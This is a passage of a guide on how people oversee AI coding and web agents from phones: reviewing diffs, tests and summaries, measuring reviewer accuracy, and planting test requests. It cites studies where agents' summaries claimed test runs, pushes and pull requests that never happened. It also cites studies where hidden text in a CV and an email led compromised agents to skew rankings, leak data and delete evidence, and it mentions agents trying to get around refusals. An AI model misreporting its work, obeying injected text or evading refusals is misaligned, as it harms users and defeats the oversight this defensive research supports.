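| The app, with a face or fingerprint check at that moment | The owner is almost certainly present | Irreversible actions that reach outside |

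Refusing a request should be easy everywhere, even on a locked phone. A stranger holding the phone can delay the work by refusing, but the owner can restart it.

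## Inspecting running and finished work

A person inspects an agent's work to check whether it is right, because they can approve every action correctly and still end up with bad work. For example, an agent may have permission for each file it edits and still produce code that bills the wrong customer.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

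While the agent is still running, the person only has to decide whether it should carry on. Watching it live is a poor way to decide. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw agents that operate websites, with the agent's written plan beside a live view of its actions. Eight participants said they switched between the two panels and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. A phone has room for only one panel at a time, which would probably make this worse. For a quick check, the list of files changed so far is more useful, because it stays still and the person can compare it with the task.

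### What each kind of evidence leaves out

| Evidence | What it shows | What it can hide | On a phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | Which lines changed | Other code that depends on those lines, and effects outside the repository | Long lines wrap, and the old and new versions don't fit side by side |
| Test results | Whether the tested cases worked | Cases nobody tested | The number of passes fits easily, but the tests themselves don't |
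| Screenshot | How one screen looked at one moment | Anything off-screen, earlier or later | A cropped image is readable, but a whole desktop shrinks until the text is illegible |
| Log of steps | What the agent did, in order | The few steps that matter, among many that don't | It takes a lot of scrolling |
| Agent's summary | What the agent reports having done | Whatever it omitted or got wrong | It is the easiest to read |

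OpenAI describes one Codex user who reviews a bug fix on the phone before getting back to the computer. The commuter in its restructuring example expects to review the result at a desk. It seems sensible to review a bug fix on the phone and leave a restructuring for the desk.

A diff can also cover less than the person assumes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's remote diff pane shows all changes since a branch split from the main version, if the branch has new commits (saved sets of changes). On the main version, the pane shows only uncommitted changes. Work that an agent commits directly to the main version disappears from the pane, so an empty pane could mean that the agent did nothing or that it committed all its work.

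Logs can contain too much detail. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) examined 96 runs in which agents carried out tasks on the web. The average run had about 12 steps, of which only three helped to verify the answer. The rest included failed attempts, page loads and scrolling. A link to the source page is shorter but may lose the agent's settings. For example, if the agent sorted apartments by price and filtered for students, the link may open the site without either setting.

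### When the tests pass

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, but participants fixed the defect in only 28 of the 71 cases with a usable result. They were highly confident in most of the solutions where they had missed it.

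In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than trust the checks, but the extra step was often general, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges but ignored refunds. The supplied example might not expose this error, but a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

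Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Fixing a defect itself takes time, so this difference doesn't show that another five minutes would have helped on the other tasks. All participants worked at a computer, where they could edit the code and run it on their own examples. Someone reading a diff on a phone usually can't do either, and may not have ten minutes.

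### The agent's own summary

The summary is the most tempting thing to read on a phone, but it is the least independent evidence because the agent is describing its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final messages with their recorded tool calls in a collection of 5,851 real coding sessions. On average, a message mentioned about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

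This low coverage is less of a problem than it sounds, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims, so even four perfect claims would have covered only 7% of such a session. Full coverage would have required 59 claims, more than readers would want in a summary.

The more serious problem is claims with nothing behind them in the log:

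| Claim in the summary | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | The agent searched the test files but never ran a test |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | The agent edited files and checked their status but never pushed |
| "Created PR #117." | The agent looked at an automated build and some settings but created no pull request |

The researchers checked 99 claims by hand and found no supporting action for 63. They drew the 99 from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so the figure isn't an error rate for summaries in general. Still, the examples include the sentences that a person in a hurry would rely on.

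Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also report that summaries drift towards the original plan when the agent has departed from it. They reduced each summary to a sequence of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then measured how much of that sequence appears in the plan and subtracted how much appears in the log. The difference grew as agents departed further from their plans.

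Part of that rise is built into the measure. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, anything the summary shares with the plan is also in the log, so the summary can't score as closer to the plan than to the log. The drift is therefore less certain than the strong correlation suggests. If the drift is real, people who approve a plan before they leave would come back to a summary that resembles the plan they remember, and would have little reason to look further.

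A summary that leaves out many actions is also a weak sign that developers will later change or remove the agent's code. In sessions where they did, the summaries left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### A better display, and more confidence in wrong answers

A better display might help if summaries are too sparse and logs too detailed. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one through three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Their agent, Magentic-UI, completes tasks in a web browser and leaves a trace, a list of its steps with screenshots.

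In the first study, people used the agent as it was. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In the six attempts with the most common error, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared ways of condensing the trace. People recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, though each display came with different tasks. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

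For the third study, the researchers added that list to the trace and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick marked a requirement as met, a yellow question mark as unknown and a red cross as contradicted. Each person judged eight finished answers, half of them wrong, using the ordinary trace for four and the new display for the other four. People could use a browser to check things, had a soft limit of five minutes per answer, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.

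| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Average confidence when people missed an error | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The counts in the middle rows follow from the paper's percentages and average ratings. By these counts, people caught no more errors with the new display than with the ordinary trace. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the ordinary trace but accepted with the new display.

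With the new display, people who caught an error did so about 41 seconds faster (0.65 standard deviations), and people who missed one were more confident that the wrong answer was right (0.85 standard deviations). Both effect sizes are corrected for the small sample, and both are uncertain. The 95% interval for speed includes zero, and the one for confidence only just excludes it. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because several judgements came from the same person.

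The display made the agent's account easier to check, but the ticks may explain some of the extra confidence. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, following the agent's trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met got a green tick that made the mistake look official.

Other work hasn't found an easy gain from changing the presentation either. In *ReTrace* (2025), people judged a model's answers correctly 17 times out of 18 when its reasoning was shown as plain text, and 16 or 17 times with interactive diagrams. The questions were easy, though, which left little room for improvement.

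### Links, independent checks and a second model

Linking a claim to its evidence at least saves the reader from searching for that evidence. The HANSEL system picks out the web pages an agent relied on and reopens them with the same filters and scroll position. If the agent looked for apartments in the wrong place, the user can see the mistake and correct the search on the same page. In a study with 14 people, HANSEL significantly reduced the time they spent on tasks they completed correctly.

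HANSEL found 86.3% of the pages that mattered, so it missed about one in seven. Links also lead only to pages the agent visited. If a cheaper apartment was listed on a site the agent never opened, no link will lead to it. A participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study complained that citations likewise kept reviewers on the agent's own path.

For code, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claimed outcome that has no verifying action in the log. "All tests pass" would carry a warning if no test run was logged. The program should build the log from recorded tool calls, as Hossain and colleagues' ledger does, because one statement by the agent can't verify another.

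If the team's build server runs the tests, reviewers don't have to rely on the agent's claim that they ran. But the server can't add missing tests, and if the agent wrote both the code and the tests, both may contain the same misunderstanding. With little effort, a reviewer can add a somewhat independent check by thinking of a case that has to work and tracing it through the code.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 software practitioners. For code written by an AI, 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was enough evidence to approve it, compared with 28.5% for code written by a person. These standards are self-reported, and *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people often miss the case that matters.

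A second model can also review the change. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested review agents on code changes with known bugs. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found afterwards, counting only its top five comments. That makes it worth running on every change, and five comments are few enough to read on a phone. But the test can't include bugs that nobody found, and these percentages don't show how many comments were false alarms.

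The review agents did worse on bugs that required reasoning across distant parts of the code. These bugs are also hard for a person to catch on a phone, so a phone reviewer gets the least help with them. Wang and colleagues add that an attacker who can manipulate the working agent may be able to manipulate the reviewing model in the same way. It helps to give the reviewing model the task and the change but not the working agent's explanation, as Anthropic does with its auto mode classifier.

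### A review order for the phone

The following order is a proposal based on these findings, and none of the studies tested it. The person reads the agent's summary after the fourth step, when they have seen enough to check it.

1. Reread the goal in its original words, and think of one case that the work has to get right.
2. Look through the files and accounts the agent touched for anything the goal doesn't explain. This should include messages sent and changes to databases, which a diff may not show.
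3. Check the test results and their source. The person needs to know who ran the tests, on which version, and whether the agent wrote them.
4. Read the riskiest change in full, and try the case from the first step on it. The riskiest part usually handles money, access, deletion or messages to other people.
5. Accept the work, return it with an instruction, or defer it to a computer.

Accepting on a phone suits a change the person can read in full, such as new wording for one email. If accepting also merges the change, the merge should apply only to the version the person reviewed.

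As with approval requests, a decision that depends on comparing several files should wait for a computer. So should one that depends on running the program, or one where the reviewer can't explain in a sentence what the riskiest change does. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept revisions to code. Greater complexity made them accept more incorrect revisions. People evidently don't become cautious enough when code gets hard to follow, so it is better to have a rule for when to stop reviewing on a phone.

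### Reviewing a reminder feature

Suppose the owner of a hair salon's booking site asks an agent to "email each customer a reminder the day before their appointment". The agent changes 240 lines in nine files. More than half of those lines are tests, and much of the rest is the email's text and layout. The summary reads "Reminders added. All tests pass."

| Step | What the phone shows | What the reviewer concludes |
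|---|---|---|
| Goal | The original request | Someone who last came a year ago should get no email |
| Files and accounts | Nine files, a new `reminded` column in the appointments table, and the email account in test mode | The request explains all of them |
| Tests | The build server ran 118 tests on this version, and all passed | The agent wrote the seven for this feature, and all seven use an appointment set for tomorrow |
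| Riskiest change | The rule that selects who gets an email | Last year's customer would get one |

In plain words, the rule is:

```
send a reminder if
    the appointment starts before (now + 24 hours)
    and reminded = no
```

The first run would email every past customer about an appointment they have already had, because old appointments also started before tomorrow and the new `reminded` column has "no" for all of them. The tests passed because none of them included an old appointment.

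The reviewer returns the work from the phone with the instruction "Only future appointments. Add a test with an old one." They have read about ten of the 240 lines, which is enough to return the work because they found a fault. To accept it, they would have had to read more to be reasonably sure that it had no faults. A phone is therefore more useful for returning work than for accepting it.

The agent corrects the rule and adds the test. It also makes the site set `reminded` back to "no" whenever it saves a booking, so that customers who move an appointment get a reminder for the new date. The change is six lines long, and every line is easy to read on a phone.

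Phone review should stop here. The website, the staff calendar and a nightly import from another booking system all save bookings through the same code. If the import saves every booking again each night, it will erase the record of which reminders have gone out, and some customers could get the same email twice. The reviewer can't tell whether this will happen from the six lines, or from the passing tests unless one of them covers the import. They choose to defer until they are at a computer, where they can open the import next to the new code, run it on a test booking and see whether a second email goes out.

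## Measuring reviewers and calibrating trust

Reviewers can't read everything an agent does, so they have to trust the work they don't read. Trust calibration is how closely a person's reliance on a system matches its reliability. The term comes from human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines. Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) is a standard account of it.

Over-reliance means trusting a system more than it deserves. A programmer over-relies on an agent if they approve its change to the live database without reading it because the agent's last twenty formatting changes were fine. Under-reliance means trusting a system less than it deserves, such as by rereading every line of those formatting changes after months without a mistake. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls over-reliance misuse and under-reliance disuse. Automation bias is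 the related tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and examine it too little.

An agent can deserve a lot of trust for formatting and very little for database work, so a single trust level won't suit everything it does. To set the right level for each kind of work, a team has to know how often the agent makes mistakes and how often reviewers catch them.

### What an approval rate leaves out

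The approval rate is the easiest figure to collect, and it is 97% for Claude Code's permission prompts. However, two teams can have the same approval rate even if only one of them catches unsafe requests. Suppose each team answers 1,000 requests and approves 97% of them. The first team's agent makes 30 unsafe requests, and its reviewers refuse exactly those. The second team's agent makes 100, and its reviewers refuse 3% of all requests at random, so they approve 97 unsafe requests and refuse 27 harmless ones.

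The rate also barely reflects the mistakes that matter most. If one request in 1,000 is unsafe, the rates for a team that catches every unsafe request and a team that catches none can differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. To judge the reviewers, someone has to know which requests were unsafe and count the answers to safe and unsafe requests separately.

### Separating skill from a habit of approving

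Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, splits a reviewer's performance into sensitivity and bias. It assumes that every request looks suspicious to some degree and that unsafe requests look more suspicious on average, though some safe requests look more suspicious than some unsafe ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for safe and unsafe requests, so it measures how well the reviewer can tell them apart. Bias is how suspicious a request must look before the reviewer refuses it.

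The calculation uses the hit rate, which is the share of unsafe requests the reviewer refuses, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests they refuse. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, where a rate of 50% falls at zero.

```
sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
bias        = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]
```

Hossain and colleagues published the counts needed to calculate sensitivity and bias for their four approval screens. With the conventional prompt, people refused 54 of 120 unsafe requests (45.0%) and 10 of 120 harmless ones (8.3%). The z values for these rates are −0.126 and −1.383, which give a sensitivity of 1.26 and a bias of 0.75. A sensitivity of zero would mean people refused both kinds of request equally often. A bias above zero means they leaned towards approving.

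| Screen | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity | Bias towards approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Action-grounded prompt | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Chronological log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consent ledger | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

People using the ledger were better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones, and they were also readier to refuse. A team can get the second effect just by telling reviewers to be strict. But if reviewers using the conventional prompt became strict enough to match the ledger's catch rate, without getting better at telling the requests apart, they would refuse about 29% of harmless requests, compared with 14% for the ledger.

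These figures are approximate because they pool 20 people per screen, who probably differed in how readily they approved. Pooling them usually makes sensitivity look lower than it is for a typical person. The sample is also small. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise in sensitivity from the conventional prompt to the ledger would run from just below zero to about 1.1. The fall in bias is more certain, at between 0.3 and 0.8. So the ledger clearly made people less inclined to approve, and it probably made them more discerning too.

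The volunteers also rated their confidence, which Hossain and colleagues scored with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and the score fell from 0.210 with the conventional prompt to 0.143 with the ledger. Most of that improvement came from people being right more often. Someone who always stated a confidence equal to the group's accuracy would have scored 0.217 and 0.155, almost as good. The volunteers' confidence therefore gave little indication of which decisions were wrong, so a team shouldn't count on reviewers to flag their own mistakes.

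Anthropic's tester study can't be analysed this way because the company didn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused. If they refused 1%, their sensitivity would be about 1.23, almost the same as with Hossain and colleagues' conventional prompt. Nearly all of the gap between the testers' 13.6% catch rate and the volunteers' 45% would then come from the testers' stronger bias towards approval. The 1% is a guess, but other research suggests the testers would have a strong bias, since each saw only one dangerous command in a whole session, while half of the volunteers' requests were unsafe.

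### Why people miss rare threats

People who search for something rare tend to miss it when it appears. In the first experiment on this, by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners have the same problem.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one, but their sensitivity didn't change reliably. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts and the researchers could get usable data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

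Some of this shift is sensible. If only one request in 100 were unsafe and reviewers kept the ledger's rates, about 19 in 20 of their refusals would stop harmless work, and a reviewer who noticed this would reasonably start to approve more. But a missed threat can lead to the loss of a database, which is worse than the few minutes a needless refusal usually wastes.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for rare or common targets and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. Searchers may also stop looking sooner when they rarely find anything.

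Obvious remedies have mostly failed. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, though it also increased false alarms.

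In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) scattered the extra targets through the task instead. In their fourth experiment, 81 people looked for a T or an O among similar letters. Each target appeared in a tenth of the 150 ordinary displays. The researchers then mixed in 50 planted displays, 40 with one target and 10 with the other. In the ordinary displays, detection of the often-planted target rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other target rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a target that never appeared in the planted displays.

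Becker and colleagues describe a similar system already used at airports, Threat Image Projection, which inserts a fictitious gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. Detection reportedly improved at airports that adopted the system, but the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't check how well it works now. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting targets didn't improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

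Finding a letter in a picture is also very different from judging whether a file contains data the user wanted to keep private. The research is a good reason to expect reviewers to miss rare unsafe requests, but it can't be used to predict how many they will miss.

### Planting test requests

A team can build an equivalent of the airport test into its approval system:

1. The program picks a moment when nothing urgent is pending and adds a test request to the approval store. Only the program can see that it is a test.
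2. The reviewer gets it on the usual screen, with the usual notification. It might ask to send `customers.csv` to an outside address when the user had asked for totals only.
3. Nothing runs, whatever the reviewer taps, because the entry has no executable action behind it. The agent never learns of the request.
4. The phone shows the result immediately: "This was a test. The file held customer names, and you had allowed only totals."

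The tests should contain invented data, so that a screenshot can't leak anything. They should also cover several kinds of danger, because reviewers who see only planted deletions may get better at spotting deletions but not leaks. Real incidents, such as an agent deleting someone else's branch or uploading an access token, are a good source of tests.

Some tests should be harmless requests that look slightly odd, because the team needs answers to both kinds to calculate sensitivity and bias.

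Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift towards missing rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that most displays contained no target. A phone that displays "Correct, that was safe" after every ordinary approval might have the same effect. It seems better to give feedback only on the tests and on real mistakes.

Staff should know in advance that the tests exist, roughly how often they come and who sees the results. The timing and content can stay secret. Anthropic's testers knew only that someone was evaluating them, which is acceptable in a one-off study but would damage trust in a workplace. If managers punish individual misses, reviewers can protect themselves by refusing anything unfamiliar, which will leave the agents idle. If the whole team of eight has a low catch rate, the cause is more likely to be the screen or the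 number of requests than the individual reviewers.

The tests also take up attention. A quarter of the displays in Becker and colleagues' experiment were planted. At that proportion, a supervisor who gets 18 real requests an hour would also get six planted ones, which hardly anyone would accept. Two or three a day is more realistic. At that rate, the tests can measure reviewers' performance, but there is little reason to expect them to improve it much.

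### How many tests a team needs

A catch rate from a handful of tests is mostly noise. To estimate a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of tests is:

```
n = 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.10² ≈ 96
```

A reviewer who gets one test per working day would need more than four months to complete enough tests. By then the agent, the screen and the work may all have changed. After one month and about 20 tests, a reviewer who scores 50% could have a true rate anywhere from about 28% to 72%. With so few tests, a monthly standard for individuals, like the one for airport screeners, isn't meaningful.

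Small teams should therefore pool their results. If eight reviewers each get one unsafe test a day, in addition to the harmless ones, the team reaches 96 unsafe tests in 12 working days. The pooled figure can show whether a new approval screen is bad or whether performance drops in the afternoon, but it can't identify the weakest reviewer. It is a little less precise than the formula suggests, because several answers from the same person contain less information than answers from different people.

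A programmer working alone can have the program draw tests at random from a prepared library, but the result will stay rough for months.

### How reliance changes with experience

The best data on reliance over time come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

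Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Newcomers check each action beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. This interpretation fits both trends, and the experienced users' approach would be reasonable for reversible work.

However, the interruptions are weaker evidence of safety checks than they seem. Anthropic used a model to classify the reasons for them. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start, so some of the difference between new and experienced users may come from which people keep using the agent.

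Relying more on an agent is better calibrated only if the agent's performance justifies it. Anthropic has some evidence of this from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. For outside customers, Anthropic didn't compare how much freedom people gave the agent with the results. In traffic from other companies' software, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex ones. If people relied on agents according to the difficulty of the work, the complex tasks should have had more human involvement. Anthropic's explanation is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. This is plausible, but it doesn't make the complex tasks any safer.

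All of this predates auto mode, which is now the default for most users. New users may start by giving agents the freedom that people used to grant gradually, and so never go through a period of checking each action.

### Whether people notice a misbehaving agent

Supervising by exception works only if people notice the exceptions. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed everyday and professional tasks with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV skewed the agent's ranking of job candidates. In another, an email made the agent leak private information in a reply and then delete the evidence.

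Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and generously counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. The share who noticed was 8.6% when the only warning was a notice at the start, 20% with a small reminder beside every answer, and 25% with an alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output and required acknowledgement. Only 2.7% of participants correctly described the attack, though about three-quarters had said beforehand that they felt confident they could spot problems with AI.

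The ranking of the three warnings is plausible, but the gaps between the warnings are uncertain because the paper gives two different sets of group sizes. Li and colleagues also argue that experts do worse than other users. With the notice alone, 6.8% of experts noticed, compared with 9.6% of the rest, or about five people versus eleven. That is far too few people to show that expertise hurts, but there was also no sign that experts were safer.

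People who noticed an attack had started with slightly less trust in AI, averaging 3.68 on a five-point scale compared with 3.96. They may have been more perceptive or just warier, and it is unclear which without knowing how often they would suspect an honest agent. Making reviewers more suspicious would, by itself, only make them more likely to suspect any agent, honest or not.

All participants used a laptop or desktop computer. A reviewer on a phone sees less of the agent's work, so there is no reason to expect a higher figure for phone reviewers.

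### Changing permissions from the record

If people rarely notice problems, a clean record is weaker evidence than it looks. The rule of three is a statistical shortcut for interpreting a clean record. After n actions with no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, an agent that has made 300 pushes without a problem probably fails on fewer than 1% of them.

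That assumes someone would have noticed every failure. If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 2%. If they notice 8.6%, as in Li and colleagues' basic condition, it rises to nearly 12%, and 300 clean pushes are very weak evidence. A team should know how well it checks an agent's results before giving the agent more freedom. An automatic check, such as comparing each push with the branch named in the task, is more useful here than a person's impression.

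No study in this area has tested rules for changing an agent's permissions. The following are a reasonable starting point:

| What happens | What the team changes |
|---|---|
| 300 checked pushes to the task's own branch, with no failure | Let these pushes run under a narrow rule for 30 days, then review it |
| One push to the wrong place | Ask before every push until someone has found the cause |
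| The agent tries to get around a refusal | Suspend all its widened permissions and inspect the session |
| The agent reports a test run that never happened | Stop accepting its reports as evidence, and read results from the build server |
| The reviewers' catch rate falls below the team's limit | Widen nothing, and reduce or rewrite the requests first |

Permissions should widen slowly but narrow immediately after a failure, because one bad push is much stronger evidence about an agent's reliability than one good push. Each change should cover only one kind of action, since reliable pushes don't show that the agent can be trusted to delete files. Irreversible actions that affect the outside world should still need a person's approval, however good the agent's record is. They are too rare to build up 300 examples, and even a 1% failure rate would be too high for wiring money.

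A long run of approvals doesn't count as a clean record, which should consist of outcomes that someone or something checked.

### When the record stops applying

This arithmetic holds only if the next action resembles the last 300. A new model breaks that assumption, even under the same product name. In Salle and colleagues' compaction tests, one model dropped more than five times as many rules per summary as another. A new task can also break it, as can an attacker, who will choose an unusual case on purpose.

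A team that discards the record whenever the model changes may never get past the first stage. An agent that pushes ten times a day needs 30 working days to make 300 pushes, and a new model may well arrive before then. Reviewers would keep getting as many requests as they did when the volume made them careless.

A compromise is to store the model version, tools and type of task with each result, and to sort permissions by how much harm a mistake would do. When the model changes, the agent can keep its permissions for reversible work inside a sandbox, since the safety of that work depends mostly on the sandbox. For actions that affect anything outside it, the agent goes back to asking for approval. The team can then rerun a saved set of past tasks with the new model, including ones that went wrong before, and restore the permissions if the results are at least as good. These tests won't reveal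 entirely new kinds of failure, so the agent's work still deserves closer inspection in the first weeks with a new model.

### What European law will require

For some uses, human oversight will also be a legal duty. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

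An agent that fixes code would normally fall outside this category, but one that ranks job candidates would fall inside it. Li and colleagues list the Act among the frameworks that increasingly require interrupting alerts, but Article 14 leaves the form of oversight open as long as it suits the risk. It doesn't require approval of every action or set a minimum catch rate. A company could confirm that a person has a stop button without knowing whether they would ever notice a reason to press it, which it could check with planted tests.

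The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.
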